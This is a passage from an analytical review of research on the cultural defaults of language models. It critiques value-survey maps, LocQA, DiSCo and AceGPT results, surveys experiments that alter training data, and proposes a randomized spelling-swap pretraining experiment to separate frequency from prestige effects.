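| Gemma 2 2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi-3 Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
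| Qwen2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

All ten models are on the self-expression side, but their positions differ widely. GPT-4o is 0.5 units from the Chinese model Yi and 3.1 units from GPT-4o mini, which comes from the same company. The average of the ten, which is within 0.4 units of Tao and colleagues' result, hides this variation.

Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the shared lean has less to do with training data than with the test, which asks every model the same ten questions in English. The test could produce this lean through answers like those of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral, which gave homosexuality the highest possible score every time. That score moves a model towards self-expression wherever the model was made.

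However, the lean also appears on a different survey of cultural values. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave that survey to eight models, and most gave answers closest to those of the United States when the prompt named no culture. The lean on the map is also hard to explain as a guess about the user, because the prompts for the map told the models to answer as "an average human being" or something similar. Accurate answers should land nearer the middle of the map.

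### What tone and chance can change

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much of a model's answer is noise. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*_seed + *σ*_prompt) / *σ*_models.

Here *σ*_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same prompt over ten runs, *σ*_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 wordings of the instructions, and *σ*_models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question.

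This shows that the survey is poor at distinguishing between models, but it isn't evidence against a lean that the models share. If all twelve gave nearly the same Western answer, *σ*_models would be tiny and the ratio could be large, even though the lean would be clear. Nguyen and Ahmad also acknowledge that adding the two kinds of noise overstates their combined size if they are independent.

The effect of tone is more worrying. Of the 30 wordings, ten were neutral, ten were friendly, such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and ten bluntly asked for a direct answer. Changing the tone moved Mistral by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.1. Each position is an average over ten wordings, so a shift as large as Mistral's is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for homosexuality differed from its original score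 in 25 of the 29 other wordings.

A claim that one model is "more Swedish" than another may depend on the tone of the prompt. The models' general lean towards self-expression is more robust. The friendly and blunt prompts increased it on average, so the neutral tone did not create it.

### The Arabic model that did not move

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that if training data caused the Western lean, a model trained on Arabic text should move towards Arab countries. They tested AceGPT-7B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 adapted for Arabic. It gave no usable answer to the national pride question in any of the 30 wordings, so they could not calculate its position. As an illustration, they substituted a neutral value for the missing answer, which placed AceGPT at about (0.5, 1.5), near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and far from any in the Middle East or North Africa. They take this as evidence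 against the data explanation.

The illustration is weak evidence. Nguyen and Ahmad did not test Llama 2, so they could not show that AceGPT had failed to move from its starting point. AceGPT's *x* of 0.5 is also lower than that of any of the ten models in the table. Arab countries lie on the low side of that axis, so AceGPT was closer to them on it than the other models were. It was too secular to be near them on the map, but the neutral value may have contributed to that, because people in Arab countries tend to report strong national pride, which counts as traditional.

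AceGPT's other answers were unreliable too. When Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the question about abortion ten times, they got only five usable scores, with a standard deviation of 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Picking numbers at random from that scale would give a standard deviation of about 2.9.

Adapting a finished model is a weak test of what pretraining does. In *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on another 30 billion tokens, 19.2 billion of them Arabic. Llama 2 had already learned from about two trillion tokens, most of them English, so the added Arabic made up only about 1 per cent of the total. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model largely on answers written by GPT-4, and used GPT-4's judgements to train the reward model. AceGPT's values could therefore come from Llama 2's English text,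 the added Arabic text or GPT-4.

The language of the test also matters, because a model may have learned Arab attitudes that appear mainly when it answers in Arabic, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of this with the 13-billion-parameter version of AceGPT. They gave models 30 questions from the World Values Survey, with prompts to answer as particular people in Egypt and the United States. Each prompt described the person's age, sex, region, class, education and marital status. They then compared the models' answers with those of the real people.

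In Arabic, Llama 2's chat version matched the Egyptians' answers exactly 23 per cent of the time, and AceGPT matched them 31 per cent of the time. In English, Llama 2 matched the Americans' answers exactly 37 per cent of the time, and AceGPT 30 per cent. Averaged over both languages, AceGPT's exact matches were slightly more common for Egyptians (30 per cent) than for Americans (28 per cent). AlKhamissi and colleagues write that all their models fit the American survey better, which is true of a measure that gives partial credit for near misses.

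Adaptation can move a model towards an Arab population. This only partly supports the data explanation, because the GPT-4 answers may have caused the change. The prompts also included where the person lived, so the study did not test defaults.

A better test would use a model trained on a large amount of Arabic from the start. *ALLaM* (2024) reports that the developers of Jais trained it from scratch on Arabic, English and computer code, although some of the Arabic was translated. Huang and colleagues asked an early chat version 20 questions in Arabic, and only 3 of the 25 people it named were Arab, compared with 31 of 62 for AceGPT. They blame Jais's fine-tuning examples, which were translated from English. If they are right, researchers would have to test even a model trained from scratch before post-training to see the effect of its pretraining text.

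### Defaults as guesses about the user

Even a perfectly reliable test does not show why a model favours an answer. In an invented example, half the people who ask a question in English are American, a quarter are Indian and a quarter are British, and each country has a different correct answer. A model that always gives the American answer is right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) for one that gives each country's answer in proportion to its share of users. Training that rewards correct answers would therefore favour giving the American answer every time, although half the users are not American.

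A model that bases its answer on a guess about the user would still have to learn who its users are, from text or from feedback in post-training. This explanation competes with the frequency explanation only where the likely users and the text would lead to different answers. Americans are a small minority of ChatGPT's users, but their share must be higher among people who write in English. Among people who write in Indonesian it must be tiny, so an American answer in Indonesian is hard to defend as a guess about the user.

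*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a test of 44 questions whose correct answers vary by place, such as the national currency, the retirement age and the usual shape of a household plug. The questions name no country. Translators put them into 12 languages and listed the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country. The researchers tested 32 models and used another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which of the listed answers each response contained.

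### American answers in other languages

One of LocQA's two measures shows how far American answers persist outside English:

US score = observed share − expected share.

The observed share is the proportion of responses that include the American answer. The expected share is how often the American answer is also correct locally. For example, LocQA gives 21 as the drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may be giving the correct local answer.

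Across the 11 languages other than English, the observed share averaged 50 per cent and the expected share 26 per cent, giving a US score of 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

Much of the excess comes from answers that list several countries. In 17.5 per cent of responses, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. Asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code, for example, a model gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. Such a list may be a sensible response to an unclear question, but it automatically raises the US score. A model that listed every country's answer would score 0.74, even if it treated all countries alike. Mor-Lan and colleagues define no equivalent score for other foreign countries, so the measure cannot show how much more often models add the American answer than, say, the German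 one.

The 6.5 per cent of responses in which the American answer replaced the local one are better evidence of a default. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gave the date of the American one. The user's likely location cannot explain this, but the question itself may have contributed. The translators were told to translate as literally as possible, and some questions suit the United States unusually well, such as whether drivers may turn right at a red light and when "the declaration of independence" was signed.

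Mor-Lan and colleagues also named the country in the prompt, so the model didn't have to guess it. Among the more accurate models, American answers made up a larger share of the remaining errors. That share can rise even as the number of American answers falls. For example, if one model makes 40 errors, 10 of them American, and another makes 10 errors, 5 of them American, the second has twice the share but half the number. Some American answers persist even when the user's location is clear.

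### The favoured country within a language

The other measure compares countries that share a language. For each country, it is

regional score = share of matches in the responses / share of matches in the answer key.

A score above 1 means the model gives answers valid for that country more often than it would if it treated the countries evenly. An answer valid in several countries, such as "peso", counts for all of them.

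In Spanish, models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over countries such as Bolivia, Honduras and Nicaragua. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In English, they favoured the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines" because countries with more speakers of the language tended to score higher. The logarithm of the number of speakers accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in scores, while the number itself accounted for 14 per cent. Countries with ten times as many speakers scored just 0.19 higher on average. That is far less than expected if the models answered for each country in proportion to its speakers, though lists of several countries would also flatten the differences.

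This partly fits the idea that models guess who the user is, but it also fits the frequency explanation, since countries with more speakers usually produce more text. Mor-Lan and colleagues did not measure text share, so they cannot say whether the models follow the number of speakers or the amount of text. Some exceptions suggest that text or prestige matters more. Colombia has more people than Spain or Argentina but is not among the countries they list as favoured, and models neglect Congo despite its tens of millions of French speakers. Comparing the amount of text on each country's websites with its number of speakers would help to separate the explanations.

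The comparison of base and post-trained models is similarly ambiguous. Mor-Lan and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same three example questions, with answers that are true everywhere, such as 2 + 2 = 4. In every model family, the US score was higher after post-training, while the differences between countries that share a language tended to shrink.

The post-trained models had higher US scores, but they also gave more answers per question, and the two increases correlated at 0.95. Post-training may mainly have taught the models to list several countries, rather than made them more American. Mor-Lan and colleagues argue that the models use the United States as the standard extra example. Testing this argument would require comparing base and post-trained responses with the same number of answers, or counting how often each foreign country appears in the lists.

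### Blaming training data without measuring it

Studies often find a Western default and attribute it to training data without examining that data. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four options, taken from four of 12 cultures, and the prompt named no country. After correction for how often each culture appeared, British options received 18.2 per cent of the choices and American options 17.0 per cent, compared with the 8.3 per cent each culture would have received if all had been chosen equally. Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian options received 3.0 per cent each.

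These shares understate the preference because each question offers only a third of the cultures. They imply that, when each was offered, models picked the British option roughly 55 per cent of the time and the Ethiopian option about 9 per cent.

Arora and colleagues conclude that the pattern is "rooted in training data imbalance" because it appears in all six models. Agreement between models suggests a common cause, but that cause could also be similar post-training or the questions themselves. One question about what people usually have for breakfast has four options, which the answer key assigns to different places: eggs to the United States, porridge to West Java, soy milk to China and toast to Britain. British people also eat porridge, and people in many countries eat eggs and toast, so a model that picks toast may be choosing the most widespread breakfast instead of a British one.

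Frequency alone also does not easily explain the small British lead, since American English is much more common than British English in the training corpora that researchers have counted. A guess about the user could explain the lean towards both Britain and the United States, because they are the only two of the 12 countries where most people speak English as their first language.

Telling the models where the user lived partly tests that guess. They chose that place's option 43 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25 per cent by chance. When the prompt also asked for a locally appropriate choice, the figure rose to between 50 and 66 per cent. The models responded to information about the user, but less reliably than one would expect if the default were only a guess. Some of the failures probably reflect gaps in local knowledge, since even with both cues the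 models chose the Northern Nigerian option only 41 per cent of the time.

In another condition, the prompt stated a fact about every option, such as that porridge is a common breakfast in West Java. The models' choices hardly changed, and Arora and colleagues take this as a sign of a deeply fixed preference. But the facts give no reason to change an answer about what people *usually* eat. The order of the facts did affect the choices. GPT-5.4 Nano picked the option whose fact came first 42 per cent of the time, and it chose the same culture in all four orders for only 36 per cent of the questions.

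Comparing the models' answers with those of people from several countries who were asked the same questions would be fairer than expecting every culture to appear equally often. If Greeks and Indonesians also chose toast when nobody named a country, the models' choice would be weak evidence of a British default.

An earlier study did use a measure close to text share, each language's share of the world's websites. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) put 94 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-4 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o in each of 21 languages. They told the models to answer as a citizen of a particular country, and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the country's average by at least half of that average. The logarithm of website share accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in error rates for GPT-4 Turbo, but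 only 44 per cent for GPT-4o.

A language's share of websites can differ greatly from its share of speakers. By Kazemi and colleagues' figures, Hindi has 350 million native speakers and 0.04 per cent of websites, while German has 95 million and 5.4 per cent. They suggest that the weaker link between website share and errors in GPT-4o reflects new data and training methods. GPT-4o made fewer errors than its predecessor in languages with few websites but more in some languages with many, including English, so general improvement alone does not explain the weaker link.

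However, the prompts named the country, so this study did not test defaults either. The way the study counted errors may also have strengthened the correlation. If a country's average is 2 out of 10, an answer of 3 is an error, but if the average is 8, an answer of 5 is not. Countries that strongly disapprove of something have averages near the bottom of the scale, so they would show more errors even if the model missed every country's average by the same number of points.

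## Experiments that change the training data

A match between training text and output cannot show whether a model favours a variant because it is common or because of something that tends to go with being common, such as prestige. Suppose a model picks the more prestigious of two variants 90 per cent of the time, regardless of how common it is, and the more prestigious variant is also the more common one in 80 per cent of pairs. The model will then pick the more common variant in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of pairs, even though frequency has no effect on its choices.

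Changing the training data can separate the effects of frequency and prestige. Researchers can make the prestigious form rarer in the training text and train the model again. The model will then switch to the other form if its preference depends on frequency, but not if it depends on prestige. *The Dialect Tax* involved no model training, so it could not identify the stage at which gaps between dialects arise. It names controlled experiments as the intended next step.

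### Estimating effects without retraining

Retraining large models was impractical for most researchers in 2022, so that year Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate causal effects from existing models. They used BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, and similar models, 32 in all. They asked, for example, whether a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with Chicago because that place appears most often with his name.

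They drew a graph of what they thought influenced what, and used it to decide which other variables to hold constant. The calculation is

P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *Z* = *z*) × P(*Z* = *z*),

where the sum runs over all values *z*. Here do(*X*) means that someone sets *X* instead of just observing it, and *Z* stands for the variables that influence both *X* and *Y*. In the invented example, *Z* is prestige. The model picks prestigious forms 90 per cent of the time and other forms 10 per cent of the time, whether they are common or rare. If half of all forms are prestigious, the formula gives 50 per cent for common forms and 50 per cent for rare ones, so the estimated effect of frequency is correctly zero.

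Elazar and colleagues compared the answer that appeared most often with a subject to the next most frequent one. For the web browser Safari, these were Apple, which appeared in 269 sentences with it, and Google, which appeared in 256. Appearing most often with the subject raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 19 percentage points in the base version of BERT, and by almost nothing in a version with random weights. The effect averaged 58 points for capitals and their countries but 2 points for places of birth. It was 6 points in a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained on the same text as BERT, so the effect of frequency also depends on the model.

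The method works only if researchers have measured everything that influences both the frequency and the answer, which Elazar and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption. This assumption is especially doubtful for cultural defaults, because prestige and fame are hard to measure. Ratings of each variant's prestige would help, but a new experiment would still be more convincing.

### Further training on changed text

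Another kind of intervention trains a finished model further, which takes less computing power than training a new one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*. They studied verbs that people use mainly in one of two constructions. English speakers say "donated the books to the library", for example, but rarely "donated the library the books".

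For each verb, they measured how much more surprising the model found the unusual construction, in bits per word. They then trained the model on 5,000 sentences that varied how often ten verbs appeared in each construction, and repeated each version five times. Before this training, the gap was between 0.91 and 0.96 bits.

| Change to the training sentences | Change in the gap (bits per word) |
|---|---|
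| Usual construction three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both constructions equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual construction three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Ten control verbs | +0.03 |

All three changes moved the gap in the expected direction, and verbs outside the experiment hardly changed. Frequency in later training text can therefore alter a model's choice between two forms. But according to the paper, the control verbs also received balanced data, so it is unclear why their gap didn't shrink as it did for the verbs with equalised constructions.

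Boosting the usual construction had two and a half times the effect of boosting the unusual one. If the usual construction starts at 75 per cent, tripling it gives 90 per cent, while tripling the unusual one gives 50 per cent. Both changes alter the odds by a factor of three, so a model that simply followed the odds should have moved equally far each way. Guo and colleagues think that an established form suppresses its alternatives, but acknowledge that pretraining had already favoured the usual construction, which may have made it easier to strengthen. If cultural variants behave similarly, adding minority text late in training may weaken a default less than adding majority text strengthens it. Cultural variants may behave differently, though, because a spelling such as "colour" doesn't sound wrong to most English speakers in the way that "donated the library the books" does.

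Nielsen and colleagues came closest to testing a cultural variant in this way. They took sentences from the British National Corpus that contained words with two spellings and made a consistently American and a consistently British copy of each. They then trained T5 further on almost all of the resulting 954,000 sentences.

Afterwards, T5 gave American forms 66 per cent of the probability after an American word and 44 per cent after a British one. The average of the two fell from 62.5 to 55 per cent, closer to an even split, as the frequency explanation predicts.

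Some of this fall could come from a general weakening of T5's preferences, since most of the probabilities moved towards 50 per cent. But when ten neutral words separated the two spellings, the probability of a British form after a British word rose from 52 to 57 per cent. T5 therefore probably learned something about British spelling from the new text, though a comparison model trained further on text with the original mix of spellings would have made this clearer.

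Adding text from a community does not always help a model with that community's variants. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) trained each of nine models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 30 million tokens of Québec French. They varied the mix of formal text (literature, Wikipedia and news) and informal text (mostly web forums). In one test, the models had to pick the meaning of a Québec expression from ten options. The table gives the scores out of 100 for CroissantLLM, the model that gained most.

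| Additional training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Formal only | 35.7 |
| 75% formal, 25% informal | 33.9 |
| Half formal, half informal | 33.7 |
| 25% formal, 75% informal | 32.2 |
| Informal only | 28.2 |
| Half and half, twice as much text | 33.8 |

Doubling the amount of text made almost no difference. Removing the literature from the full mix, while keeping the total at 30 million tokens, lowered the score from 33.7 to 28.3. Removing the Wikipedia articles, which made up twice as much of the collection as the literature, left the score almost unchanged at 33.8. Informal text alone lowered the score on Québec expressions in eight of the nine models but raised the score on standard French expressions in all nine. The two strongest models got worse at Québec expressions even with formal text.

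Khan and colleagues suggest that the older literary works contain traditional expressions that rarely appear in forums. If so, the results fit the frequency explanation, provided that frequency is measured by counting the expressions rather than the amount of Québec text. Nobody has counted them, however. The study tested only whether models understood the expressions. The researchers also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which may have limited the effect. Nile-Chat, the model that favours Egyptian Arabic over the standard language, was trained on roughly 40 times as much additional text.

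### Changing the text during pretraining

Changing the pretraining text is a stronger test, because the model has had less time to form a preference from other text. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) used early snapshots of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers changed the next batch of training text, resumed training for 150 to 500 steps, and compared the result with a model that had resumed on the original batch.

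They first studied facts that the model had learned during that stretch, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They made three kinds of change:

- **Replacing documents that mentioned both terms**, such as "Paris" and "France". This affected 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of documents. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer for that kind of fact.
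- **Replacing documents that mentioned either term.** This affected 17 to 44 per cent of documents and stopped the model from learning the facts.
- **Moving documents that mentioned both terms into an earlier batch.** The model then learned many of the facts sooner, but not all of them.

Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the effect came from the chosen documents rather than from general damage to the model. The average effects were consistent, but adding documents did not always teach the model a particular fact, and removing them did not always prevent it from learning one. Earlier batches may have contained the same facts, and a model can combine information from several documents.

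Results also varied by chance when Nadkarni and colleagues repeated training on identical text. They chose some exam questions because the original model had learned the answers during that stretch of training, but models retrained on the same text got only 78 to 90 per cent of them right. An experiment on cultural variants would therefore need several runs of each version, or it might mistake chance for an effect of the text.

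Their experiment on gender is more like a change of cultural variant, because it replaced one form with another. In documents that mentioned a stereotypically male or female profession, they changed pronouns of the expected gender to the other gender. They then tested the models on sentences containing two professions and a pronoun, such as "developer", "designer" and "she". Before the change, the models were better at identifying the right person when the pronoun matched the stereotype. This advantage shrank in both models after the change. However, the test measured how the models interpreted pronouns, not which ones they would write.

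Two older studies trained small models from scratch. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) varied how often the singular and plural forms of 60 verbs, such as "adds" and "add", appeared in BERT's training data. They removed every sentence containing these verbs from the Wikipedia text, then put back a chosen number. In one series, they kept one form at 100 occurrences and varied the other from 1 to 10,000.

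BERT chose the wrong form more often as that form became more common relative to the correct one, even though the grammar of the sentence allowed only the correct form. A simple classifier could identify whether a form was singular or plural from BERT's internal activity about equally well at every ratio. BERT therefore had the information it needed but often chose the more common form anyway. This is the clearest evidence that relative frequency can cause a model to prefer one form to another. If frequency can override grammar, it should also be able to decide between "color" and "colour", where both forms are correct.

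But a preference can also come from text that contains neither form. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 125 million parameters on 88 million words. They studied pairs such as "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog", where people tend to put the shorter phrase first. They measured this tendency in the models as a correlation, which is more negative when the tendency is stronger.

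| Sentences of this kind in the training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 |
| Every sentence in both orders | −0.33 |
| Every sentence in the opposite order | 0.03 |
| All removed | −0.24 |

The models still put short phrases first when trained without such sentences. This tendency gradually disappeared when Yao and colleagues also rearranged the remaining sentences to put longer phrases first. The models had evidently learned it partly from the word order of other sentences.

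In the same way, a model might favour "color" partly because it has read "flavor" and "harbor". T5 generalised only weakly from real spellings to invented ones, so this effect may be small for spelling. It could be larger for weddings or meals, because much more related text describes them. If so, changing the frequency of a single variant would underestimate how much all the training text contributes to the default.

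### Preferences between equally common forms

Some experiments have produced a preference without any difference in frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that matched frequencies would prefer the correct answer half the time. A model with 86 million parameters preferred it 59 per cent of the time, while models with 3.5 to 26 million did no better than chance. As the title suggests, this may be because correct answers follow rules and are easier to compress. A spelling that follows a regular pattern might have a similar advantage.

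*Formality is Favored* (2024) bears more directly on prestige. It trained models on conflicting facts about 1,000 invented people, such as two birthplaces for the same person, with the same number of descriptions in each of two writing styles. The models favoured facts from formal text. Prestige could therefore affect a base model by making it learn more from prestigious text, and not just by making some variants more common. But favouring a fact is different from adopting a spelling, and nobody seems to have run the same test with cultural variants.

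### Experiments with cultural text

Researchers have also changed cultural text in bulk. *IndoBias* (2026) trained an Indonesian version of BERT from random weights on different collections of text, some entirely Indonesian and others with 10 per cent Javanese and 10 per cent Sundanese. It measured the model's social biases at 20 points during training. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) fine-tuned models on sets of examples that were the same size but had different linguistic properties, then tested them on Arabic, Japanese and Chinese culture.

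Both designs can show that the choice of training text matters, but they can't isolate the effect of a variant's frequency, because adding Javanese text also changes the language, subjects and authors. No one appears to have trained models from scratch on texts that differ only in how often a cultural variant occurs.

### A swap experiment

The experiment described here is a new proposal, although most of its parts come from the studies above. The simplest version, swapping "color" and "colour" throughout a corpus, could not separate the effects of frequency and prestige if each word is a single token, because it would only rename the two tokens. "Colour" would replace "color" everywhere, including in American newspapers and on university websites, and so take on both its frequency and its prestige. The model's preference would therefore reverse whichever of the two had caused it.

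Researchers should instead set the share of each spelling at random, as follows:

1. Choose about 200 pairs of spellings that have the same meaning and that the tokenizer splits into the same number of tokens.
2. Divide the pairs into five groups. At each place in the corpus where either spelling occurs, choose one at random, so that the American form has a share of 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.
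3. Make five versions of the corpus and rotate the groups, so that each pair has each share once. Train at least three models on each version, with different random starting weights.
4. Use the same tokenizer throughout. A tokenizer rebuilt for each corpus might store newly common spellings as single tokens, which can itself make them more probable.
5. Measure the probability of each spelling in neutral sentences. Then have the models write answers at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens.
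6. Post-train all the models on identical data and repeat the measurements with the same settings. Do this once with the listed words removed from the post-training data, and once with their usual American majority.

Because the choice is random at every occurrence, neither the author nor the surrounding words can predict the spelling. The text share *q* of the American form is therefore the same in every kind of text, and researchers can compare it with the probability *p* that the model gives that form:

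log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* log(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

If the model matches the text exactly, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. A *b* above 1 means the model exaggerates whichever form is more common. With *b* = 1.5, for example, a text share of 75 per cent becomes a probability of 84 per cent. An *a* other than 0 means the model favours one form even when both are equally common. Sampling at temperature *T* divides both *a* and *b* by *T*, so comparing models at different temperatures would be misleading.

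| Explanation | Before post-training | After identical post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The commoner spelling leads, with *a* near 0 and *b* near 1 | The spelling that was commoner in pretraining still leads |
| Amplification | The commoner spelling leads, and *b* is above 1 if pretraining amplifies | *b* rises, even with the listed words removed |
| Post-training | The models differ according to text share | All the models favour the same spelling, whatever its share in pretraining |
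| Word splitting or meaning | One form leads at equal shares because of its tokens or its other meanings | The same form probably still leads |
| Prestige | The form from formal text leads at equal counts | Its lead grows if raters also prefer it |
| Faults in the test | Probabilities follow text share, but the test's score does not | The score depends more on the wording or scoring than on text share |

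More than one explanation could be right, so the results might combine several of these patterns.

The basic design removes differences in word splitting, meaning and prestige, so testing those explanations requires extra runs. To test word splitting, researchers could use pairs of spellings that have unequal token counts and make the complete exchange described above. Each spelling would then have the other's frequency and prestige, so if the new model's preferences were not the exact reverse of the old model's, the difference would have to come from the words themselves or from chance.

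To test whether a word's other meanings affect the model's preference, researchers could use "lift" and "elevator" and change only the training passages about the machine. If the model favoured "elevator" even when each word appeared in half of those passages, the other uses of "lift" might be the reason.

To test whether prestige matters, researchers could train one model on data in which one spelling appears only in encyclopedias and newspapers and the other appears equally often but only in forum posts, then train another model with the spellings swapped. Half the prompts would have to be in each style, because if only frequency matters, the models will favor each spelling in prompts that resemble its sources. If prestige matters too, they should produce the spelling from the formal sources more often overall.

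Researchers who know the true text share can also check the tests. DiAlign, for example, should class more answers as American when American spellings have a larger share. If its score hardly changed across the models while their spelling probabilities did, it would be a poor measure of a spelling default.

Pretraining would take little compute on a small scale. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) trained GPT-2 from scratch on 50 versions of a corpus, three times each, with the same tokenizer and settings. Each run took 25 to 40 minutes on one GPU, and all 150 took about 75 hours. The basic design above needs only 15 runs, but each would take longer because the corpus must be large enough to contain 200 pairs many times over.

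Models that small would make poor chatbots, so the post-training part needs a larger model. Researchers could start from an early snapshot of OLMo 2 1B, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, and change all the text used in the rest of training. The snapshot would already have learned something from the original spellings, but their influence should be small if the snapshot is early enough.

Cultural variants that involve more than a word, such as religious weddings, are harder to swap. Replacing "temple" with "mosque" in a story full of Vedic chants would produce nonsense, and the model might learn that the text is unreliable. Researchers would have to change the number of whole documents instead. They could write pairs of wedding stories that differ in religion but not in length, style or setting, and vary how many of each go into the training text. They would also have to remove or balance the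 existing documents about such weddings, which would be difficult because many never name the religion.
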